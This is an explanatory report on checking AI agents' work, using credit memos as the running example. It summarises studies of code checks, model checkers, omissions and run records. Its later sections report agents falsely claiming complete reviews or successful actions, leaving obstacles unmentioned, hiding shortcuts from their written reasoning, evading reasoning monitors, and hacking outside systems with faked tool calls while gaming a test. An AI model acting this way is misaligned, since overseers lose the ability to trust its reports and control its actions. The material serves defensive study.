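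The engineers listed every field in a spreadsheet and marked whether its value already existed in the log. More than half of the fields were already there, including times, severity levels and operators' descriptions. The engineers had ordinary code fill those fields and used the model only for questions that needed interpretation, such as whether a problem was still active. The model attached each answer to the identifier of a log entry. Code then built every record from the original entry and added only the fields assigned to the model. If the model returned a different severity level, the code kept the original and logged the discrepancy.

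This raised the share of summaries that met the contract from 0% to 47% on 15 synthetic logs. The engineers compared the failures with the inputs and found that every failing log came from a shift when the operator had recorded no equipment conditions. The contract required content even when there was nothing to report. They changed the code to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This raised the share to 73%, and further fixes raised it to 100%.

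The final figure measures whether every section was present, not whether the model's interpretations were right. Microsoft had not checked its division of the fields with experts. The rule about empty sections is also useful for other documents, such as credit memos. If a memo has no section on legal disputes, the officer can't tell whether the bank looked for any. Writing "no disputes found in the 12 files" tells the officer what the bank searched, but code should write that sentence only if the search ran.

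### Evidence contracts for housing-guarantee reports

*From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim, 2026) describes a system for South Korea's housing market in which code determines even more of the document's content. Under a *jeonse* lease, the tenant pays a large deposit, which the landlord must return when the lease ends. A public institution can guarantee the repayment, and the system helps its analysts monitor defaults. A forecasting model first predicts next month's default rate for one type of housing in one region. Code then fills in an evidence contract, a set of labelled facts that the report must stick to: the forecast, the recent average, the main risk factors, the important periods, comparable past cases and any warnings about small samples. The language model only turns these facts into prose.

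Code also labels the direction of the risk as "Up" if the forecast is at least three percentage points above the recent average, "Down" if it is at least three points below, and "Flat" otherwise. After drafting, rule-based code checks the label, numbers, units and time periods, and looks for leftover internal terms. A language model helps look for unsupported claims.

Kim tested eight language models on 24 synthetic cases. For the full report, the models received the raw data alone, the data with the evidence contract, or the data with the contract and a fixed outline. The table shows how often the reports passed four of the checks.

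| Check | Raw data | With contract | With contract and outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main risk factor | 90.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Mentions the important period | 21.9% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| Gives the exact figures behind the direction | 70.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Handles the high-risk past case correctly | 77.1% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

Weaker models gained most from the contract. Across all the questions in the test, it raised GPT-4o's average quality score from 8.56 to 8.77 out of 10, and that of EXAONE, a locally run model, from 2.15 to 4.09. An institution that can't send its data to an outside supplier may therefore be able to use a smaller model of its own.

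Fifty-one analysts and other professionals also rated a sample report from the system, giving it an average of 4.25 out of 5 for helpfulness, and 90.2% supported a pilot. Only 62.7% agreed that the report helped them detect errors or overstatements, the lowest result in the survey. The survey had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

One of the test cases shows what the contract doesn't check. The forecast default rate was 23.71%, well below the recent average of 32.92%, so the correct label was "Down". But loans and deposits were still 87.38% of the homes' value on the system's loan-to-value measure, and rents on the lease index were falling. An analyst who closed the case because of the label would have made a mistake that no check on the report could catch. A report can also accurately reproduce a wrong forecast. In a test on 246 past monthly default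 rates, each for one type of housing in one region, the forecasting model identified only 14 of the 25 highest.

### Statements without a rule

A checker needs a policy for statements that none of its rules cover. Accepting them can let through false statements that nobody foresaw, but rejecting them will remove a lot of accurate text. In two samples of numbers that the checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not certify, 57% and 72% had proper support, so a bank that deleted every uncertified number would lose more supported numbers than unsupported ones.

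The bank can choose a policy for each kind of statement. It can reasonably reject the word "approved" when there is no record of the approval, or a quotation that has no match in the sources, because genuine ones should be easy to support. An uncertified figure can stay in the draft, marked for the officer to look up. A sentence such as "the forecast depends on a contract that ends next year" also needs to stay, since no rule is likely to cover it and it may be the most useful sentence in the memo.

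The bank should test a rule on old memos before letting it block new ones. Wahi lets a rejection by code override an approval by a model, never the reverse, because a model, unlike code, can be persuaded to change its decision. But one rule in the same system required an extract from a contract to share at least half its words with the passage a human reviewer had marked, and it failed correct extracts that left out standard wording.

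### How much of the document to give to code

The case for having code do as much as possible is that a model can't alter what it doesn't write. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested this with statistical reports. When a model wrote freely from fixed results about brain scans, repeated runs had 32.3% of their numbers in common. A template that let the model choose the findings raised this to 61.1%. When code also chose the findings and fixed their numbers, their direction and how strongly they could be worded, the figure was 98.5%. In a second test, on clinical trials, human reviewers found that the version controlled by code reversed the direction of none of the results it stated clearly, while the other methods reversed 5.6% to 14.3% of theirs.

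Code can also handle calculations that nobody programmed beforehand. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) proposes that the model write a program instead of giving a result directly, because an analyst can read the program, test it and run it again with the same outcome. The analyst still has to check the program for mistakes, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue.

One objection is that no rule can state the valuable part of an analysis. In one of the brain-scan results, obese and normal-weight people differed in 10,041 connections between brain regions, but only 8 differences remained after the analysis adjusted for body mass index, the measure that defined the two groups. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate but badly misleading. The system by Fan and colleagues avoided this by keeping the two numbers together and forbidding phrases such as "independent obesity effect",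 but it could do so only because somebody had already understood the problem and written a rule for it.

The bank could also write a rule that recalculates the furniture maker's ability to repay without its largest customer, but it can't foresee every applicant's weakness. A strict evidence contract could make the memo worse, because a model limited to the listed facts can't include a risk that has no field. The bank can reduce this danger by adding a section for other concerns, where the model may combine any facts from the 12 files. Code can still check the figures and quotations in that section, but the officer has to judge the reasoning.

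## Checks by a second language model

Code can confirm that a quotation appears in the loan agreement, but it can't determine whether the quotation supports the memo's claim. The bank could use a model checker to assess that support. A model checker, which researchers also call an LLM judge, is a second language model that reviews the agent's sources, actions or draft. It can assess meaning, but it can also make many of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

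### Checking one claim at a time

A thorough check starts by splitting the draft into separate claims, because one sentence often contains several. "The factory is worth £3 million and secures the older loan" contains two, and each needs its own evidence. The harness then fetches the source that the draft cites for each claim and gives both to the checker, which reports only whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. If a claim fails, the harness blocks the draft or returns it to the agent with the reason, usually with a limit on the number of revisions.

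A second language model can catch errors that a search for the number would miss. The £3 million figure appears in the valuation, but it is for the factory after a planned extension. A model that reads the whole paragraph can detect that condition and reject the claim.

The result of a check depends on which sources the checker receives. If the memo gives 2031 as the older loan's due date and cites the cash-flow forecast, a checker that receives only the forecast will approve the claim. It can detect that the forecast and the loan agreement disagree only if it receives both.

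Another method uses one call instead of 40 or more. The model receives the whole memo and all the sources, along with one open question, such as "Is this memo accurate and complete?" It returns a single verdict or score, which doesn't show which claims it examined.

### A test on radiology records

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a check by a second language model adds to permissions and rules. The team, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, built a simulated radiology department with synthetic patients. Each agent had one of three jobs: summarising a finding and recording who had been told about it, preparing the radiology section for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment), or updating the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

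The study used 48 base scenarios. For 43 of them, the researchers made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the left, although the department's own report placed it on the right. These statements contained no instructions, so they were not prompt injections. Six agents each worked through all 91 versions under three levels of safeguard, for a total of 1,638 runs.

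At the first level, the agents had only permissions and basic input checks. The second added 11 rules in code, which checked, for example, whether a cited report was the current version and belonged to the right examination. The third added a model checker, Gemma-4-31B, which ran on the institution's own server. It received each proposed entry and every document the agent could open, and checked for overstated certainty, wrong negations, wrong timing and contradictions between sources. It checked for omissions when the agent forwarded its work or reported that it had finished. An agent could revise each blocked entry twice.

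Ordinary code then compared the saved entries with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on beforehand. The researchers rated an error as high-severity if it could have immediate consequences for the patient. Recording the wrong side for a finding that needed treatment was one such error.

| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error (95% interval) | Without a misleading document | With a misleading document | Tasks completed correctly |
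|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Permissions, rules and model checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

The intervals overlap, but every agent faced the same scenarios at each level, so comparing results within each scenario is more precise. By that comparison, the rules lowered the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, but the interval runs from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase, so they may have had no effect. Adding the model checker lowered the rate by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). Together, the rules and the checker lowered it by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5), about a third of the errors.

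These figures average over all six agents, an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory. The effect was not clear for any single agent. Error rates differed far more between agents than between safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. A hospital using the worse agent would gain more from switching to the better one than from adding both safeguards. However, a Claude model helped draft the scenarios, and the researchers can't rule out that this gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

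In one run, the checker stopped an error that the rules alone would have let through. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to record the follow-up of a growing lung nodule as completed, although the latest report recommended a biopsy. The rules and the checker both blocked the first attempt. The second attempt satisfied the rules, but the checker blocked it because the status contradicted the recommendation. The third attempt passed.

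Most blocks stopped correct entries, 125 of 196 (64%) with rules alone and 404 of 595 (68%) with the checker added. These false alarms did not measurably reduce the number of completed tasks, because the agents could revise and try again. But in one run, the safeguards blocked a correct summary by MiniMax M3 four times, and the agent finished without saving one. If every block went to a credit officer instead of back to the agent, about two-thirds of the blocks the officer reviewed would be false alarms.

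In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a high-severity error still reached the record. Sometimes the agent removed only the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

### Errors with a source behind them

Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, and the share was the same whether or not a high-severity error followed. Of the high-severity false statements they wrote in those runs, 58% cited that document as their source. Most agents had therefore read the misleading statement and accepted it, but MiniMax M3 often made errors without opening the document.

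Although the checker had access to the same documents, 17.4% of these runs ended with a high-severity error. Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two of the agents with a more capable checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of the much smaller Gemma model. The error rate was 2.1 percentage points higher, with an interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. Blocks fell from 240 to 135, and a similar share were justified (28% compared with 32%).

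The researchers conclude that the remaining errors came from content that looked well supported, so a more capable checker could catch few more of them. That is plausible, but they tested the larger checker only once with each of two agents, and the interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement.

The furniture maker's forecast is a document of this kind. A model checker may miss that the forecast's due date conflicts with the loan agreement, but the bank's rule that a signed agreement outranks a forecast would resolve the conflict the same way every time. Where there is no such rule, Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and requiring the agent to state the uncertainty. They also suggest that a person confirm before a task is closed, because 55% of the high-severity errors arose when the agent reported completion, for example without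 having sent a required query.

### Why checkers miss omissions

A checker can compare a wrong date in the memo with the sources, but the missing clause about the first lender's consent leaves no text in the memo to compare. Fox and colleagues, who found many missing facts in their audit of clinicians' notes, also tested whether model checkers can detect omissions.

The researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on a checked list drawn from the consultation, and the other was the same note with one planted error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They then tried eight versions of the open question on 495 of these pairs. The versions differed in whether they asked about accuracy alone or also about completeness, whether the answer was a yes/no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the model answered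 once or eight times.

To measure how well a checker separated the two notes in a pair, they calculated

$$D = \frac{W + T/2}{N}$$

where $W$ is the number of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, $T$ is the number of ties and $N$ is the number of pairs. A checker that guessed would get 0.5. For added or altered content, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94. For omissions, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Even the best of them gave the flawed note a lower score in only 43% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%.

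In practice a checker has to assess each note without a perfect copy to compare it with. Two versions of the checker flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The best of the scored versions detected 8.3% of the omissions and falsely flagged 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The cause seems to be that an omission gives the model nothing to examine. A model can check for an invented allergy by searching the transcript for the words in the note, but if the note leaves out a real allergy, the model has no words to search for. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test of the same weakness outside medicine, which traced it to how language models process text. A model relates the tokens in its input to one another, and a missing sentence has no tokens. When the AbsenceBench researchers put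 a visible marker wherever text was missing, models recovered much of the lost accuracy. A checker can't use that remedy, because placing the marker requires already knowing where the omission is.

Rewording the question, taking votes and having software search for a better prompt did not solve the problem either. These changes mostly made the checker flag more notes of both kinds or fewer of both.

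### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers had the model start from the transcript instead of the note. The model lists the facts that the transcript establishes and then looks for each one in the note. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" For the credit memo, a checker could list every restriction on new borrowing in the two loan agreements and then look for each one in the draft.

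Fox and colleagues tested two ways of checking a note for missing facts. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and further calls check whether the note contains each of the roughly 38 remaining facts. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second method is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check the note for them. The researchers found this prompt by automated search, but it worked well only after they let the model reason at length before answering.

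| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 | A score and comments |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

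The pipeline succeeds partly because of how it combines the answers. On a subset of the notes, its rule about critical facts detected 20.6% of omissions. Flagging notes that contained a low share of the listed facts detected only 7.6% from the same answers, with the same rate of false alarms. One missing fact among 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

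These rates make a flag much more informative than a pass. Suppose 20 of every 100 credit memos left out something important, and the pipeline worked as well on memos as on clinical notes. It would flag about seven memos, five of them correctly. Of the 93 it passed, 15 would still have an important omission, so a pass would lower the officer's estimate of the chance of an omission only from 20% to 16%.

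The thresholds also have to be set again for each kind of document. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 real notes from their census of AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out more facts than the test notes did, and some of the other notes that were flagged may have had genuine omissions that the census's strict procedure rejected. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others.

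Both methods almost always missed an omission when the note mentioned the fact somewhere else. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. In a credit memo, the section on existing debt might leave out the consent clause while an appendix mentions it, so an officer who relies on the debt section won't see the clause.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting added content. The share of facts it found separated the notes in those pairs with a score of only 0.66, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list. A bank using the pipeline would therefore need a second check that starts from the memo's claims and looks for support in the files.

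The first step, listing the facts, would be harder with credit files. A consultation yielded about 39 facts, but the furniture maker's 12 files contain thousands, most of which don't belong in the memo. Someone would have to tell the checker which kinds of fact to list. That is easier than specifying a sound analysis, but the list would still omit any risk that nobody had thought of.

### Steady verdicts with unstable reasons

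One way to test a checker is to run it repeatedly on the same draft and see whether the verdict changes. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) shows why a steady verdict can be misleading. Four models checked 320 texts from two simulated personnel tools, which wrote performance reviews and career statements respectively. Each model judged each text 90 times at temperature zero, for a total of 115,200 judgments.

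For each question, such as "Is the word count 200 or less?", the model gave a reason and a yes-or-no verdict. The verdicts agreed in more than 99% of repeated runs. To measure how consistent the reasons were, Shergadwala grouped matching reasons and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

| Type of question | Runs in the largest group of matching reasons |
|---|---|
| Word limits | 19% and 30% |
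| Tone and style | 35% to 83% |
| Whether the text included enough examples or skills from a list | 92% to 96% |

When checking a word limit, a model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and approve the text both times. At least one count must be wrong, so the model did not reach both verdicts by counting correctly. Low agreement between runs is less worrying for tone, since a reviewer could fairly cite different phrases on different days as evidence that a text is encouraging.

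The four models are old, and a newer one may well count better. The test also measured only whether the verdicts were consistent, not whether they were correct. Even so, the result is a reason for a bank not to treat ten identical approvals from one checker as ten pieces of evidence, or to file the checker's explanation as proof that someone verified the memo. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything that code can verify and keeping model checkers for questions of meaning.

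A model's ratings can improve when it writes its reasons before its score. Wahi spent four rounds rewriting the criteria for a model that rated software, without bringing its ratings closer to the reference scores. Wahi then had the model write its reasons before the score instead of after it, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. According to Wahi, a model that writes the score first then produces reasons to justify it. The gain is modest and comes from a single test of 54 software directories, and most of the reference scores came from a model calibrated to human experts. The format that Shergadwala describes also put reasons before the answer, so this order doesn't guarantee reliable reasons.

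### When a rule and a checker disagree

Suppose the memo calls the valuation "approved" but no approval record exists, so code blocks it. Even if the model checker finds the statement reasonable in context, the failed rule overrides the model's judgment under Wahi's order of precedence, and the memo stays blocked. The model can also reject a draft that passed every rule, so a draft must pass both checks to be released.

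A draft is written to be convincing, and a model reviewer may react to its style. In one of Wahi's tests, a software library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The model reviewer rated it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. In another test, an agent reviewing a contract flagged a three-year, automatically renewing term that broke company policy. The model reviewer failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. A model reviewer also reads the same applicant documents as the agent, so a source file could contain an injected instruction aimed at the reviewer.

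The reviewing model in Wahi's own system sometimes approved bad changes. The system repeatedly rewrote the prompts of agents that reviewed contracts and software. Code screened each proposed change, a model then reviewed it, and the system tested the changes that passed. In about 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The model had approved six of these, but the agents' results got worse when the system tested them. In one case, the share of test cases passed fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. A bank can also test a prompt change this way, but it can't test whether a single memo's recommendation is sound before it lends the money.

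Letting rules make the final decision works only as well as the rules themselves. In the radiology study, half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a status for which nobody had defined a check. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the agent, only four of the rules' 35 blocks were justified. If the model checker could overrule such a rule, it could let through a convincing false claim as well as a true one. A better remedy is for a person to correct the rule, or to release the blocked draft and record why.

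This order also costs the least, because the harness can reject a draft with a missing approval record without paying for a model call.

### Scale and shared blind spots

The best argument for model checkers is that nothing else can judge meaning at this scale. A credit officer might need most of a day to compare 40 claims with 12 files. In the omission study, checking a clinical note cost between half a cent and 45 cents. Checkers are also fairly good at detecting false statements. Fox and colleagues gave one of their open-question versions 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error that doctors had labelled. It had no source to compare the texts with, but it detected 51.3% of the errors at a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the correct texts. Wahi and Shergadwala both document serious failures but still want models to do the checks that code can't.

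The checker learned from much the same kind of text as the model that wrote the draft, so it may find the same mistakes plausible. The problem could be worse if both are the same model, because models tend to rate their own output too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, and the mean gap was 1.22 places. Better answers can't explain this gap, because each comparison is between rankings of the same answer.

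Splitting the review into yes-or-no questions reduces favouritism but doesn't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used questions that code could settle, such as whether a program passes a given test. Most of the 12 models tested were more likely to overlook a failure in their own program than in an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so the ratio compares rare errors. In a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote of five models from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

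Some of this may not be favouritism, because a model that fails on a hard problem will probably also struggle to judge answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare a model's judgments of its own wrong answers with its judgments of equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models judge selections instead of written text. The preference disappeared when the models were not told whose selection they were judging, but returned when the researchers added the labels "self" and "other", even if the labels were false.

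The bank can choose a checker without settling this debate. If the agent misread the loan agreement because its wording was difficult, another copy of the same model will probably misread it too, whether or not it favours its own work. A checker from a different developer reduces both risks, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different developers for medical use. The harness should also not tell the checker which model wrote the draft. Leaving this out takes no extra work, though the evidence for it is mixed, since revealing which model was the author slightly weakened the preference in the medical study.

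In the radiology study, Gemma-4-31B was both the checker and one of the six agents, so the study included a small test of the same-model problem. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked that agent's work instead, high-severity errors fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 5.9. The test had only 48 scenarios and one run of each variant, which is too little data to distinguish a serious bias from none.

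## Records of what the agent did, and why its own account is not enough

An agent usually ends its work with a short report, such as "I reviewed all 12 files and checked every figure against its source." This report is produced differently from an entry in a conventional log, though a credit officer may read it the same way. To create a log, a programmer adds an instruction straight after the code that opens a file. The instruction writes a line such as "opened older loan agreement, 14:02:11", and the line appears only if the program reaches that instruction. Such logs can be wrong, for example if the programmer put the instruction in the wrong place, but anyone who reads the code can find the mistake.

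A model generates its closing report token by token, as it does the memo. Its input normally includes the results of its tool calls, which makes an accurate report more likely, but no code connects the words "all 12 files" to the number of files the agent opened. Most reports on document reviews describe complete reviews, so the model may write "all 12 files" after opening nine. Reporting work that the run record shows the agent did not do is called overclaiming. The run record is the harness's log of inputs, tool calls, results, checks and approvals.

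### Files the agent never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming with a test called OverclaimBench. They gave agents five review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a server configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for a task fitted into every model's input, all the tools worked, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

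To find out what an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines that occurred in only one file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the result of a tool call, whether made by the agent or by subagents to which it had delegated part of the work. A file name or a command to open the file did not count. Ordinary code did all this counting. A language model then compared the agent's final answer and saved report with the list of untouched files and classified what the agent had disclosed.

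Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as touched. The table shows how the agents described those 774 incomplete reviews.

| Agent's account of an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

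Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it often falsely claimed that its review was complete. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. A bank that compared models by counting explicit false claims in their closing reports would have ranked Grok-4.6 best.

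The researchers had planted defects in the files and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to identify each one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. The two groups had different mixes of tasks, some with harder defects, so skipped files may not explain the whole difference. It is more direct to compare defects by whether all the necessary lines had appeared in the agent's tool results. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when the lines had appeared and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

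When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, the agents more often touched every file, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. One possible reason is that the main agent can rely only on the subagents' reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

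The 67.9% figure is a poor estimate for a memo based on 12 files. The researchers chose large, interconnected collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, and suppliers have since released newer models. The harness itself can avoid much of the problem by putting the text of all 12 files into the model's input, but the 83.2% figure suggests the model may still overlook something in it.

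### False success and unmentioned obstacles

Agents also report actions that never took effect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the airline's database has no record of it. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of these (35.6% of the failures and about 6% of all runs).

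False success made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. The share was 3% in the telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether a change had worked. That check may explain the difference, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis worth testing because the tasks differed in other ways too. The bank can add a similar check with almost no effort by having the harness check the draft folder when the agent reports that it has saved the memo.

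A missing file is a harder case, because the agent may work around it without writing anything false that could be checked. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its agent for programmers, substantially reduced these omissions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI called off the release of an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had and had not taken.

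Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a grader sees only the final report, training may reward a convincing claim of completion over an honest account of a gap. The training tasks may also have been so easy that the model always finished them, in which case training never separated finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. The researchers did not test either explanation. OpenAI had tried to correct the problem in an earlier model by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

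If one of the furniture maker's bank statements will not open, the harness receives the error message whether or not the agent mentions it. Code can therefore put a line at the top of the memo: "The agent could not read the June bank statement."

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning is also generated text, so it may not be a reliable record of why the agent did something. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures. In those cases it wrote an average of 1,274 characters of reasoning, much more than the other models, but used them to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

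Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

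OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" does not stop most of the bad behaviour and teaches models to hide their intent. Developers can repeatedly expose a model's written reasoning to training signals by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for doing so in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A bank cannot find out whether something similar happened to the model it rents. Models may also get better at keeping things out of their reasoning without any such accident. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

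Reasoning is still useful when it contains an admission. OpenAI found that models often stated their intention to cheat, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag these passages. If the credit-memo agent writes "I can't find the agreement, so I'll use the forecast", the bank has a good lead, but it learns very little when there is no such admission. The bank may receive only another model's summary of the reasoning, which OpenAI recommends for suppliers who don't want to show users the original. The harness should keep whatever it receives, but label it as the model's account.

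### What a run record should contain

The harness should write the record, because it carries out the tool calls and receives their results. It should store the record where the agent has no write access. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined an incident in which agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected someone to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

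For the credit memo, a sound record would have these fields:

| Field | What the harness stores | What the bank can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run number, application, requester, start and end times | Which run produced the memo, and who asked for it |
| Sources | Each file's name, version and digital fingerprint | Whether the agent had the signed agreement or an earlier draft |
| Instructions | The full prompt and the officer's request | Whether an instruction had changed since the last memo |
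| Model | The supplier, the version reported with every call, and settings such as reasoning effort | Whether two memos came from the same version |
| Harness | Code version, available tools and permissions | Whether the agent could have opened another customer's files |
| Tool calls | Arguments, time, and the full result or error, including calls by subagents | What the agent searched for and what it got back |
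| Model input | The exact text sent to the model at each turn | Whether a particular clause ever reached the model |
| Drafts | Every version, with its fingerprint | When a figure first appeared or changed |
| Checks | The version of each rule or model checker, the evidence it received, its verdict and any override | Why a false statement passed |
| Approval | The person's name, the time and the fingerprint of the approved version | Whether the released memo is the one that person approved |

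The model-input field is necessary even when tool calls are recorded, because a harness may shorten a long result before passing it on, or drop old results to make room for new ones. The tool-call record would then include text that the model didn't have when it wrote the sentence. Subagents also need particular care. The coding tools in OverclaimBench stored their subagents' activity separately and in different ways, so the researchers had to collect it before they could measure coverage.

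A model's name may not identify its version. Eminovic and colleagues, who ran the radiology study, recorded the version identifier returned with each call to the hosted models. The supplier of GPT-6.1-Sol offered no dated version, so it could update the model without changing the identifier. The researchers could record a fingerprint of the model file for the models on their own server.

The bank can make later tampering visible by chaining the entries together. If $e_n$ is the entry at position $n$ and $H$ is the function that computes a digital fingerprint, the harness stores with each entry

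$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1})$$

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so if somebody alters entry 5, the stored fingerprints no longer match from entry 5 onwards. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all of them. To guard against this, the harness can send the latest fingerprint to a separate system at the end of each run.

Even an unaltered record is evidence only of what the agent did during the run. If the furniture maker's accounts are fraudulent, the record will show that the agent copied the revenue figure correctly, but not that the figure is false.

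### Linking each statement to its source

The run record contains everything the agent read, but an officer who doubts one of the memo's 40 factual statements needs a way to the relevant passage. The model can attach a link to each statement as it writes, and the harness can store the links in a separate table. For the factory's value, the link might look like this:

| Part of the link | Example |
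|---|---|
| Statement | "The factory is worth £3 million." |
| Kind of statement | A figure taken from a source |
| Source | The valuation report, identified by its fingerprint |
| Passage | Page 7, with the exact position of the words |
| Route | Tool call 14, which first brought the passage into the model's input |
| Certainty | Definite |
| Date the statement refers to | The date of the valuation |

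The writing tools in the radiology study required much of this. Agents had to submit structured statements, each with a level of certainty, a time reference and the sources they relied on. Code could then identify which false statements cited the misleading document. The researchers did not score the tools' optional free-text field. A bank that links only the figures in a memo to their sources would likewise leave the prose unchecked.

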